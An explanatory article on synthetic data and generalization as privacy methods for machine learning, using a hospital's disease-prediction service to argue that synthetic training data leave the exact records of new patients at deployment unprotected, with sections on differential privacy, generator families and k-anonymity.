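# Synthetic data as a privacy method for machine learning, and why it does not protect the records that new clients submit

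## Where a machine-learning service handles personal records

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. An organization trains a generative model on real records, uses it to produce new ones and releases those in place of the originals. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) lists the United Nations, the Royal Society and the OECD among those who advocate sharing sensitive tables this way, and mentions government projects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel that use synthetic data to release census data. Generalization, an older approach to the same problem, keeps the real records but makes their values coarser, for instance by replacing an age with an age band.

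Organizations use synthetic data to limit what others can find out about the people in a dataset. A machine-learning service, however, takes in personal records at two times. It needs a large collection of records to build a model, then one more record each time somebody wants a prediction. The people in the collection may be entirely different from those who later want predictions, and a method that protects one group does not necessarily protect the other.

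### A hospital and its cloud provider

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to reduce the personal data that machine learning uses, describes a hospital that wants to predict each patient's likelihood of developing a certain disease. The patients are the clients, the people whose data the service receives, and the hospital is the collector. The hospital lacks the resources to train and run a model, so a cloud company does both.

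The work starts with the records of past patients, called the original records, which the hospital gathers from paper forms, online surveys and medical devices. One record might hold a name, a date of birth, a postcode, a blood pressure reading, smoking habits and a note of whether the patient later developed the disease. Patients may withhold an item or add random noise to it before submitting their data. The hospital then merges some measurements, drops others, removes the names and sends the result to the cloud company. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the known outcomes. The hospital may also keep some version of the data to improve the model later or for another project.

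The next stage is deployment, also called inference, when the trained model answers queries. The hospital takes a new patient's measurements, prepares them as it did the earlier ones, and sends them to the cloud company, which runs the model and returns a risk score. The hospital may share the score with the patient. This patient need not have been in the original records.

*From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on collecting coarser data from clients, points out that deployment requires even more detailed client data than training does. A training set has a fixed size, but clients keep sending queries for as long as the service runs.

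### Six points of access

In their survey, Staab and colleagues distinguish six places along this route where somebody could look at the data. The table describes them in plain words.

| Point of access | Stage | What a person with access sees |
|---|---|---|
| Collection for training | Training | The original records as patients submitted them |
| Preprocessing for training | Training | The original records after the hospital has prepared them, before the model's training |
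| Collection at deployment | Deployment | A new patient's record as the patient submitted it |
| Preprocessing at deployment | Deployment | The new patient's record after preparation, just before it goes to the cloud company |
| Storage | Any time | Whatever the hospital has kept |
| Trained model | Any time after training | The model, but no records |

The party with access might be a thief who has broken into a server, an eavesdropper on the network, or the hospital itself, if patients do not trust it. Staab and colleagues treat these cases alike because the risk depends on which data are visible at a point, not on who sees them. They do separate the model from the other five points, where an intruder can read records directly. An intruder with only the model has to infer the underlying data from its parameters or answers.

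Protecting a record at an early point often protects it at later points too. If a patient gives the hospital only an age band, nobody who handles the form later can read the exact age from it. Protection added at a late point does not cover earlier ones, so even if a hospital makes its model leakproof, patients must still trust everyone who handled the records before the model existed. Training and deployment each begin with a new submission, so the six points do not form a single sequence.

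### What identifies a person

Researchers who study the publishing of tables sort columns by what they reveal. A direct identifier, such as a name or a social security number, identifies one person by itself. Quasi-identifiers, such as birth date, postcode and sex, usually do not identify anyone individually but may do so in combination. A sensitive attribute is a value that nobody should be able to connect with a particular person, such as the diagnosis in the hospital's table.

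The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy authorities of the EU's member states, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A camera overlooks a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs. Only one person does both, so the combination identifies that person, although neither attribute does alone.

Real datasets behave the same way. Netflix once released more than 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 customers, after removing the customers' identifying details and slightly altering the ratings. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, reports in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) that researchers could pick out 99% of the customers' records using eight ratings with dates known to within 14 days. Two ratings with dates known to within three days were enough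 for 68%. Hardly anyone would have thought of film ratings as identifying information, which shows how hard it is to decide in advance which columns are the quasi-identifiers.

Classical methods still depend on that decision. The best known is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a table to occur in at least k records. As Staab and colleagues noted in 2023, such methods also tend to assume a single sensitive column, while European law covers all personal data. Under that law, a patient's exact date of birth deserves protection in its own right, not only because it might help someone find the diagnosis.

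### Three risks and three attacks

European guidance sorts the ways in which a supposedly anonymous dataset can fail into three risks, which the Article 29 Working Party defined in 2014:

- Singling out is the possibility of isolating records that identify an individual. Example: the hospital's table contains exactly one man born in 1931 in a certain postcode.
- Linkability is the ability to connect two records about the same person or group, within one database or across two. Example: someone matches a hospital record to a membership list by birth date and postcode.
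- Inference is the possibility of deducing the value of one attribute, with significant probability, from the values of others. Example: every woman over 80 from one village has the same diagnosis in the table, so a neighbour who knows that a particular woman of that age was a patient can guess hers.

The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines were open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). They turn the risks into three tests. One test, No Record Isolation, requires that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to one individual. Another, No Linkage, requires that nobody be able to link a record "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same person's record in another dataset, as William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* reports. Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous, and failing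 any of them means further analysis is needed.

The remaining test, No Inference, counts only "specific and meaningful" inferences against the data. These must concern one identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and depend on the data in question rather than on facts about the population at large. One way to check is to produce the data with and without the person's record and see whether the inference works only when the record is included. The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose anonymized loan history shows that people with certain attributes tend not to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant, who was never in the dataset, and infers a high risk of default. The dataset can still pass the test. That is reasonable for the loan history, but the test does not cover the file that the applicant has just given the bank.

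Researchers measure such risks by attacking the data or the model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a given person's record was among the original records. In the EDPB's example, someone uses a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club to work out that Alex is a member. If the original records all came from a hospital's cancer patients, the same discovery could disclose an illness. Attackers commonly train several imitation models, some with the target's record and some without it, and then check which group the real model resembles more.

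In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record tries to infer the rest, such as whether a patient smokes, given their age, postcode and blood pressure. Good statistics can easily be mistaken for a leak here, because a useful model will show that smokers run a higher risk, and anyone can apply that to any smoker. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore call it a privacy violation only if the synthetic data reveal significantly more about a person when that person's record is among the originals than when it is not.

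Reconstruction means recovering a record's exact values. An attacker targeting a generator tries to recover whole original records, for example by sampling from it repeatedly. Reconstruction also includes attacks on a single coarsened record, such as working out a patient's exact age from an age band, an occupation and a marital status.

Risks and attacks do not correspond one to one. Ganev and De Cristofaro pair attribute inference with the risk of inference, and membership inference with linkability, because a successful membership inference attack ties a person to the original records. They treat reconstruction as evidence of all three risks. The EDPB instead discusses membership inference under the risk of inference. For the hospital's new patient, it matters more which records each attack can target. Membership inference always concerns the original records, so it does not threaten someone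 who was never among them. Reconstruction can start from any record that an intruder obtains, including one that a patient submitted this morning.

### Differential privacy

An attack that fails proves little, since a better one may follow. Differential privacy is a mathematical property of an algorithm, and it holds against future attacks as well as known ones. Let A be an algorithm with some randomness in it, such as a training procedure that adds noise, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's record. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

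$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one person's record can change the probability of any result. Delta (δ) is an extra allowance for cases in which that limit fails, and it should be negligible. Suppose D includes Maria's record, D′ does not, and δ is zero. At ε = 1 the factor is at most about 2.72, so if a result has a 10% probability without her record, its probability with the record is at most about 27%. The inequality also holds with the datasets swapped, so that probability is also at least about 3.7%.

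The strength of this protection depends on ε. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking that Maria's record is equally likely to be in the data or not. When ε = 1 and δ = 0, the attacker can become at most 73% certain that it is. At ε = 5, that limit is above 99%. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed the method, but NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a lack of standards makes it hard to use well.

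The guarantee comes in two forms, which differ in who adds the noise. In the central form, clients trust the collector. The hospital gathers exact records, and whoever trains the model adds noise during training, commonly to the gradients, the small corrections that training makes to the parameters. This protects the trained model but none of the other five points. It can also expose more records at collection, because noisier training needs more records to reach the same accuracy.

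In the local form, each client adds noise before submitting anything. Suppose the hospital asks its patients whether they smoke, and each answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from a smoker as from a non-smoker, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If a share p of the patients smoke, the hospital should expect 1/4 + p/2 of them to answer "yes", and it can estimate p quite well from a large number of answers. During training, this protects patients from collection onwards, but it usually makes the results much less accurate.

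For a single new patient, there are no other records to average out the noise. The model would receive the wrong smoking status one time in four, which would make the risk score less reliable. Staab and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the local form does not apply at deployment, where clients want results on their true data. By 2025 they had softened this position, saying that clients can add noise at deployment but that doing so puts an upper bound on how useful the answers can be.

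Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, meaning that no computation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the original records. This holds because, for any function f of the output, f(A(D)) falls in a set T exactly when A(D) falls in the set of outputs that f maps into T, and the inequality already covers that set. A hospital that has trained a generator with differential privacy can therefore draw as many synthetic records from it as it likes, and train further models on them, without additional privacy loss. Retraining the generator on the original records does add to the loss.

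Suppose the hospital trains such a generator and sends the cloud company only synthetic records. The company trains the disease model on them and opens the service to new patients. Which of the six points of access has the hospital protected?

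## How synthetic records and generalized records are made

Synthesis and generalization both start with the original records and produce a table that the hospital can send to the cloud company, but the steps in between are quite different.

### From original records to a tested model

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 past records. It puts 2,000 aside and fits a generator to the other 8,000. Fitting means adjusting the generator's parameters until its output resembles the real records, both within each column and in how the columns vary together. The hospital can then draw as many new rows as it wants, each generated from a fresh set of random numbers. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the synthetic data products of 2018 to 2022 mostly produced a single dataset, after which the generator was of no further use. Newer products let customers query the generator and request particular kinds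 of rows, for instance to rebalance a dataset.

The hospital then checks the sample. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely the synthetic rows statistically resemble the real ones, from utility, which is how useful the synthetic rows are for a particular task. In *Anonymize or synthesize*, Johann, Otte and colleagues (2024) fitted four generators to the records of heart-failure patients, drew a test dataset from each and kept the generator whose data had the highest fidelity score.

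A column of categories scores one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic frequencies. If 20% of the real patients smoke and 26% of the synthetic ones do, the column scores 1 − ½(0.06 + 0.06) = 0.94. A column of numbers scores one minus the largest gap between the real and synthetic cumulative distributions. Similar scores compare pairs of columns, and the generator's overall grade is an average of these scores.

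Many organizations also check whether synthetic rows are too close to real ones. One common test measures the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest original record, then does the same for real records that were not used in the fitting. The synthetic data pass if their closest rows are no closer to the original records than the closest held-back records are. Another test counts exact copies. Ganev and De Cristofaro object that these tests are not based on any formal definition of privacy, although half of the leading vendors rely on them alone. Each published score is also computed from the original records without privacy protection.

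Finally, the cloud company trains the disease model on the synthetic rows, and the hospital tests it on the 2,000 real records that it set aside. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes training on synthetic data and testing on real data as a typical evaluation for tables. A test on synthetic rows could mislead, because a model might score well by reproducing the generator's mistakes. The paper also warns that synthetic data can look good on general measures and still produce a poor classifier. The model receives the real test records with their exact values, as it will receive new patients' records at deployment.

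### Families of generators

The easiest generators to understand use marginals, which are tables of counts for one column or a few columns together. For example, the number of smokers and non-smokers in each age band is a two-way marginal. In the Naive Bayes approach, which Cormode and colleagues describe, the hospital picks a target column, such as the diagnosis, and counts how often each diagnosis occurs with each value of every other column. To make a row, the generator draws a diagnosis, then draws age, smoking status and blood pressure separately, each from its distribution among patients with that diagnosis. The synthetic rows therefore keep only the part of the link between smoking and blood pressure that the diagnosis explains.

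At the other extreme, a generator can hold a probability for every possible combination of values. With 20 yes-or-no columns, that means more than a million probabilities, far too many to estimate from 8,000 records. The 190 two-way marginals of the same columns have only 760 cells between them. A method named PrivBayes takes a middle course. It builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of which columns depend on which, and counts only the combinations that the diagram connects. Its choice of connections rests on a measure similar to mutual information,

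$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

which is zero when two columns are independent and grows as one column reveals more about the other. Two later methods refine the choice. MST joins the columns into a tree along the strongest connections, while AIM repeatedly looks for a marginal that its current model reproduces badly and adds it.

Other statistical methods include Gaussian copulas and decision trees. Gaussian copulas reproduce each column's distribution and the correlations between pairs of columns. Decision trees split the records into ever smaller groups and draw values from the matching group. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) notes that both methods are transparent but produce output with a predictable structure that attackers can exploit.

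A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into rows, and the discriminator classifies rows as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. After training, the generator alone produces the synthetic rows. CTGAN, a version for tables, expresses each number relative to one of the peaks in its column's distribution, and it trains on rare categories more often than they occur in the data. GAN training can be unstable, and it can end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of row.

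A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has two networks. An encoder maps each real row to a small region of an abstract "latent space", and a decoder reconstructs the row from a point in that region. Training improves the reconstructions while keeping the regions close to a simple known distribution. To make a new row, the hospital draws a random point from that distribution and decodes it. *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026) describes VAE training as stable but the output as often too smooth, which in a patient table could mean too few unusual patients.

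Training a diffusion model involves adding noise to real rows in many small steps until they are unrecognizable, while a neural network learns to reverse the steps. To generate a synthetic row, the model starts from pure noise and applies the reversed steps. TabDDPM adapts this to tables by adding Gaussian noise to numbers and randomly switching categories, separately for each column. TabSyn first uses a VAE to turn each whole row into a point in latent space, then runs the diffusion there. Cormode and colleagues report that TabSyn outperforms TabDDPM on a wide range of tasks.

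Language models can generate records as text. The GReaT method rewrites each record as a sentence, such as "Age is 34, smoker is no, diagnosis is asthma", and continues training an existing language model on these sentences. The model then writes new sentences one piece at a time, each depending on those before it. It may write an impossible value, such as a blood pressure of "no". SynLM, another language-model generator, prevents this by allowing only continuations that form a valid value.

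CTGAN and its VAE counterpart, TVAE, are now the usual baselines, according to *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), while diffusion and language models match the real data more closely. Research has also moved beyond general likeness to preserving causal effects, which would matter to a hospital studying whether a treatment works. *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (2026) penalizes the generator during training when the synthetic data distort these effects.

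### Where noise enters in private training

None of these procedures by itself stops a generator from reproducing a patient's record. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data are inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception", and researchers have measured the leakage in attack experiments. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding noise while the generator is fitted.

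To generate records from marginals with differential privacy, the hospital selects a set of marginals, counts them in the original records and adds random noise to every cell. It then fits a distribution over complete records as closely as possible to the noisy counts and samples from it. If the original records influence which marginals it selects, the selection needs noise as well. Fitting and sampling need no additional noise because they use only the noisy results, and post-processing does not weaken differential privacy.

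How much noise is necessary depends on the sensitivity, the largest change that one person's data can make. A patient with one row changes one cell of a marginal by one, so the sensitivity is 1. For ε below 1, Gaussian noise is sufficient if its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to about 9.7 patients. A count of 4,000 smokers hardly changes, but a count of three patients with a rare disease can't be distinguished from the noise. Each further marginal adds to the privacy loss. Ten marginals at ε = 0.5 each add up to ε = 5, though more refined accounting can give a lower total. The hospital therefore has to choose its marginals carefully, and it cannot rely on the synthetic data to preserve patterns it did not measure.

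Most neural generators learn through gradients, so the noise goes there. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, takes a random batch of about B records and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each one. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, adds the gradients together and then adds noise in proportion to C:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

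The training algorithm shortens any patient's gradient that is longer than a limit C, combines the gradients with random noise, adjusts the parameters by the result, and repeats with another batch. If C is 1, a gradient of length 8 shrinks to an eighth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is. Without the limit, one very unusual patient could move the parameters so far that no fixed amount of noise would hide that patient's effect. Computing and shortening the gradients one by one makes training much slower, and good results usually require larger batches.

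PATE-GAN trains several discriminators, each on its own share of the original records, and adds noise to their majority vote on whether each generated row is real. Another discriminator learns from the noisy results, and the generator learns from that discriminator, so neither the generator nor this last discriminator uses the original records directly.

Simpler generators often work better under differential privacy. Cormode and colleagues summarize a benchmark of 12 private generators on seven datasets, in which most of the GANs failed to reproduce even the distributions of single columns. Marginal-based methods did better on both basic statistics and machine-learning tasks. In another experiment they cite, a private version of CTGAN did not improve when the researchers relaxed the privacy setting. Neural generators may still have an advantage on tables with many columns, and as of 2025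 nobody had systematically compared private diffusion and language models with the best marginal-based methods. In a survey published in a journal in July 2026, Ponomareva and colleagues write that marginal-based methods still dominate private synthesis of tables.

These guarantees are usually defined for data with one row per person. If a patient can have up to five rows, one for each visit, the hospital has to run the algorithm at about ε/5 to give each patient a guarantee of ε.

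### Generalization, suppression and k-anonymity

Generalization does not require a generator. Publishers often combine it with suppression, which *Achieving k-anonymity privacy protection using generalization and suppression* (Sweeney, 2002) defines as not releasing a value at all. For example, a hospital might delete an unusual entry or leave out a whole record.

The usual target is k-anonymity. Someone who knows a patient's quasi-identifiers then has at most a 1/k chance of picking out the right record (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025, *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*). Finding the k-anonymous table that loses the least detail is computationally hard, so software searches for a good one. Johann and colleagues used the program ARX to make 1,326 heart-failure records 2-anonymous. ARX replaced numbers with the average of a cluster of similar values, merged grades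 of severity where necessary and deleted some yes-or-no entries. It had to drop only two records.

A k-anonymous table can still disclose a diagnosis if every patient in a group with the same quasi-identifiers has that diagnosis. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues therefore proposed in *ℓ-diversity* that every group also contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, which in the simplest reading means ℓ different values.

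This condition can be misleading when one value is rare. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez give the example of a table where 99% of people test negative for a disease. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as possible, yet it raises each member's apparent chance of having the disease from 1% to 50%. In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) introduced t-closeness, which deals with such cases by requiring that the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. The protection weakens as t grows.

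Intruders can sometimes partly undo a generalization. If they know that the software coarsened each record no more than necessary, they may be able to rule out some exact values. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that practical software rarely keeps coarsening to this minimum, and that suppression and averaging cannot be reversed.

None of this applies to synthetic data, because k-anonymity is a condition on the finished table, regardless of how the table was made. Cormode and colleagues point out that a generator that copied every real record k times would satisfy k-anonymity.

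### Fixed bands and varying bands

In global recoding, identical records always receive identical generalized values. The simplest version has one fixed set of bands for each column, so everyone aged 25 falls into 20–29, whatever their other answers. *Mondrian Multidimensional K-Anonymity*, by LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan, also allows the bands to depend on several columns at once. In its example, a 25-year-old man in one postcode goes into the band 25–26, while a 25-year-old woman in a neighbouring postcode goes into 25–27.

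In local recoding, even identical records may receive different bands. *Utility-Based Anonymization for Privacy Preservation with Less Information Loss* (Xu, Wang and colleagues) shows this with a table of six people, two of whom are 30 years old and live in the same postcode. The 3-anonymous table with global recoding puts both into the age band 25–30. With local recoding, one goes into 24–30 and the other into 30–32. Local recoding keeps more detail about age, with bands that span six and two years instead of eight and five, but the postcode ranges become slightly wider.

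Local recoding suits a finished dataset but is awkward on a form, because a new patient aged 30 would not know whether to tick 24–30 or 30–32. In 2023, Staab and colleagues designed a method for clients who submit coarse data themselves. They therefore required that the bands be the same for everyone and not overlap, and that clients be able to choose each band without considering their other answers.

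### Six records worked through

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has records for six patients, with age as the only quasi-identifier and diagnosis as the sensitive attribute. The hospital generalizes each age to a fixed ten-year band.

| Original age | Diagnosis | Generalized row |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Asthma | 20–29, asthma |
| 27 | Diabetes | 20–29, diabetes |
| 34 | Asthma | 30–39, asthma |
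| 38 | Asthma | 30–39, asthma |
| 61 | Diabetes | 60–69, diabetes |
| 67 | Heart disease | 60–69, heart disease |

Each band occurs twice, so the result is 2-anonymous. It is not 2-diverse, because both patients in their thirties have asthma. A neighbour who knows that a 34-year-old is in the table learns the diagnosis without knowing which row is that patient's.

If any two different diagnoses count as equally far apart, the t-closeness distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares. In the whole table, the shares are 1/2 asthma, 1/3 diabetes and 1/6 heart disease. The distance from the whole table is 1/6 for the patients in their twenties and 1/2 for those in their thirties. It is also 1/2 for the patients in their sixties, even though they have two different diagnoses, because neither patient has asthma, the most common diagnosis in the table.

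For synthesis, the hospital counts the diagnoses in each band:

| Age band | Asthma | Diabetes | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30–39 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–69 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These nine counts are all that the generator learns. It draws an age band, each with probability 1/3, then a diagnosis according to the shares within that band. Finally, it draws one of the ten ages in the band, all equally likely. Six draws might give:

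| Band drawn | Diagnosis drawn | Synthetic row |
|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | Diabetes | 64, diabetes |
| 20–29 | Asthma | 29, asthma |
| 30–39 | Asthma | 31, asthma |
| 30–39 | Asthma | 38, asthma |
| 60–69 | Heart disease | 62, heart disease |
| 30–39 | Asthma | 36, asthma |

One row, "38, asthma", is identical to an original record. The match is a coincidence, because the counts contain no exact ages and the generator was just as likely to produce "37, asthma". In a table this small, each draw has a 2 in 15 chance of matching an original record, so six draws produce at least one match about 58% of the time. A test for exact copies would flag this row even though it reveals no one's age.

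That test would miss what the generator reveals. Anyone who can draw from it without limit will notice that every row in the thirties has asthma, and can infer the 34-year-old's diagnosis just as the neighbour did from the generalized table. The generator is not differentially private either. A sample of six includes heart disease about 67% of the time, but the probability would be zero without the 67-year-old's record. The inequality therefore fails at every ε unless δ is at least 0.66, which is far from negligible.

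To make the generator private, the hospital could add Laplace noise to all nine counts, including the zeros. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while no count is higher than 2. The noise would obscure nearly all the information in the six records, though it would barely change counts in the thousands.

| | Generalized table | Synthetic table |
|---|---|---|
| Does a row correspond to a person? | Yes, each row describes one real patient | No, even if a row happens to match one |
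| Number of rows | Six, or fewer after suppression | As many as the hospital draws |
| Formal guarantee | At most a 1 in 2 chance of picking a patient's row | None, unless noise enters during fitting |
| Age format for a model trained on it | A band, such as 30–39 | An exact age, such as 36 |

The hospital keeps all six generalized rows because every band contains two patients. If it added a 45-year-old to the table, it would have to suppress that record or merge two bands. The generator could produce a million rows from the same nine counts, but they would contain no more information about the patients than the counts do.

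The input formats differ because of the purpose of synthesis. Cormode and colleagues write that synthetic data should typically have the same columns and possible values as the original data, so that it can replace the original. But Johann and colleagues also fitted generators to records they had already anonymized, which can carry the coarser values into the synthetic rows. Where ARX has replaced ages with averages instead of bands, a model trained on the generalized records also still takes a number. Ordinarily, though, a new patient aged 36 only has to tick 30–39 for a model trained on generalized records, while a model trained on synthetic records requires the exact age.

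## The argument that a new client's record stays exposed

A model trained on synthetic records with exact ages needs an exact age from every new patient. Staab and colleagues stated the consequence in one sentence of their 2023 paper on collecting coarser data, writing that synthetic data generation "cannot protect the privacy of new clients sending their real data" at deployment. They ran no experiment to test this.

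The remark accompanies a table that rates nine privacy technologies at collection, training and deployment. In the column for the privacy of a new client's record, synthetic data get an empty circle, which means no protection. Central differential privacy, in which the collector adds the noise, gets the same mark. The last row is the method Staab and colleagues themselves propose, in which clients submit generalized values.

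Other researchers have made the same point about training-time protections in general. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* that such methods protect the training set but do nothing for "runtime data", the records that a finished model receives. Tran and Fioretto (2023) wrote more cautiously in *Data Minimization at Inference Time* that privacy research focuses mainly on protecting training data and may leave users exposed once a system is running. Both groups had an interest in making this point because they were also introducing methods for deployment, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

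In their 2025 survey, Staab and colleagues classify synthetic data as a method that the collector applies after clients have handed over their data, and only to training data. They don't repeat the sentence about new clients, but they make the same point about dataset distillation, a related technique that condenses a training set into a few artificial examples. Distillation leaves clients' data unprotected at deployment, because the model needs the original data points then.

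This classification answers the question of what a hospital protects when it trains a generator with differential privacy and sends the cloud company only synthetic records:

| Point of access | Does the synthetic data protect records here? |
|---|---|
| Collection for training | No, the hospital gathers exact records first |
| Preprocessing for training | Yes, the cloud company receives only synthetic records |
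| Collection at deployment | No |
| Preprocessing at deployment | No, the model still needs exact values |
| Storage | Only if the hospital deletes the real records |
| Trained model | Yes, within the limits of the generator's guarantee |

### The argument in steps

The hospital fits a generator to the original records, D, draws synthetic records from the generator and trains a model f on them. A new patient with record x then asks for a prediction, f(x).

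Any privacy guarantee for the generator concerns D. Differential privacy, for example, compares the generator's behaviour on two datasets that differ in one person's record. If the new patient is in neither dataset, the comparison does not involve x. If the new patient is also a former patient, the guarantee covers the old record but not the one submitted today.

To compute f(x), the hospital asks for x. Now consider an intruder at the point of collection, who sees some submission v and tries to reconstruct the patient's personal attributes from it. Staab and colleagues measured the risk in 2023 by the average share of personal attributes that the best possible attacker gets wrong. With P as the set of personal attributes and h as the attacker's guessing rule, this error is

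$$R = \min_h\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\mathbf{1}\{h(v)_p \neq x_p\}\right]$$

When v = x, the attacker copies the submission, and R is zero. Neither D nor the generator appears in the formula, so no improvement to the generator can raise R. A generator could even ignore D and draw patients from an invented distribution. This would protect past patients perfectly, with ε = 0, and probably make the model useless, but the new patient's reconstruction error would still be zero.

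An experiment with text supports this argument for private training, which protects the same people as private synthesis does. Du, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Forward*, attacked the numerical representations of sentences that clients send to a language model. Training the model with DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients, gave no protection against two attacks that recover the text. When clients added noise to the representations before sending them, these attacks' success rates fell by up to 88 percentage points.

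The argument rests on one premise that a designer can change, namely that the collector receives x itself in readable form.

### Submitting a coarser record

Suppose the patient instead applies a fixed function g to the record x and submits only g(x). If g maps two records to the same result, no attack can distinguish them using the submission alone.

If a patient's age is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, the exact value carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of information. A ten-year band carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the other 3.32 bits stay private. An attacker guessing the exact age is always right after seeing it (R = 0), right one time in ten after seeing the band (R = 0.9), and right one time in a hundred after seeing nothing (R = 0.99).

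Real attackers can do better than one in ten, because ages are not uniform and a patient's other answers contain clues. Counting bits also leaves out what those bits reveal about the patient. Staab and colleagues gave the example of a medical attribute with four values, a₁ to a₄, where only patients with the first two need medication. The collector learns who needs medication if a₁ is grouped with a₂ and a₃ with a₄, but not if a₁ is grouped with a₄ and a₂ with a₃. Both groupings halve the number of possible values, and a standard measure of information loss gives them the same score.

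If the model's task were to predict the need for medication, however, only the revealing grouping would be useful. A prediction is itself information about the client, and no choice of g can hide it from the collector, because the collector computes it.

What g can hide is everything that the answer does not depend on, which may be a great deal. Tran and Fioretto illustrate this with a lender that scores applicants on job, location and income, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and approves a loan if

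$$\text{job} - 0.5\cdot\text{location} + 0.5\cdot\text{income} \ge 0$$

An applicant with a job score of 1 gets the loan whatever the other two values are, since together they can lower the total by at most 1. If another applicant has a job score of −0.9 and a location score of 1, even the highest possible income leaves the total at −0.9, so the lender can refuse without asking about income. Withholding a value is the coarsest possible generalization because it puts all possible values in a single band. In this example, the questions depend on the applicant's earlier answers, so the lender doesn't use the same g for everybody.

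### Generalizations that work on new records

Anonymizing the hospital's table does not automatically produce a suitable g. In the example with six patients, the generalized table has the age bands 20–29, 30–39 and 60–69. A new patient aged 45 fits none of them. Suppressing the record at deployment would mean refusing the patient a prediction. Merging bands at that point would not help, because the model has learned from the old ones.

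Other techniques for tables fail for similar reasons. Swapping exchanges values between records, so it can't protect a patient who arrives alone. Replacing ages with a cluster's average also requires other records to form the cluster. In their 2023 table, Staab and colleagues therefore mark conventional table anonymization as not applicable at deployment. Publishers release a table once, so these methods don't need to work on records that come later.

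For a record x with d attributes, a usable generalization has the form

$$g(x) = (g_1(x_1), \dots, g_d(x_d))$$

in which each gᵢ looks at one attribute only. Besides working attribute by attribute, g must be global, meaning the same for everyone, and its bands must not overlap. These are the conditions that Staab and colleagues set for clients who coarsen their own data. Their definition also requires a fourth property, which the released table lacks: the bands must cover every possible value. The hospital in the example could add bands for patients under 20, from 40 to 59, and 70 or over.

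The added bands make the form usable but do not ensure good predictions. None of the six original patients was between 40 and 59, so the model would have learned nothing about that band.

These properties suit a paper form, and software can relax some of them. Goldsteen and colleagues describe a program that assigns a band after looking at the whole record, and a questionnaire that adjusts later options to earlier answers. Both can hide more detail at the same accuracy. If the program runs on the collector's server, though, the client must first send it exact values. With fixed bands, clients can see for themselves that they never disclose an exact value.

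The bands should also stay the same over time. If a patient ticks 30–39 on one form and 35–44 on a later one, anyone who obtains both can work out that the patient is between 35 and 39, ignoring any birthday in between. The four properties also don't guarantee that several patients will share each combination of bands, so a patient with rare answers can still be unique. Staab and colleagues listed formal guarantees for this kind of generalization as future work.

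### Could the client synthesize the record first?

If synthetic records protect past patients, a new patient might send one too. The patient's phone would download the generator, produce a synthetic record and submit it for scoring.

If the phone draws the artificial patient without using x, the submission reveals nothing about x. But the score is then for a random artificial patient, so every patient has the same chance of receiving any given score. The simplest method of this kind replaces every record with the same constant, which gives perfect privacy and no usefulness. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) call it the null mechanism in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, a study of disguising records before a model uses them.

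The phone could instead generate an artificial patient similar to the real one, such as a 34-year-old with nearly the same blood pressure in place of a 36-year-old. The submission would then depend on x, so the phone would be perturbing the record, even if the software is called a synthetic data generator. A closer match makes the score more accurate but also makes the attacker's task easier.

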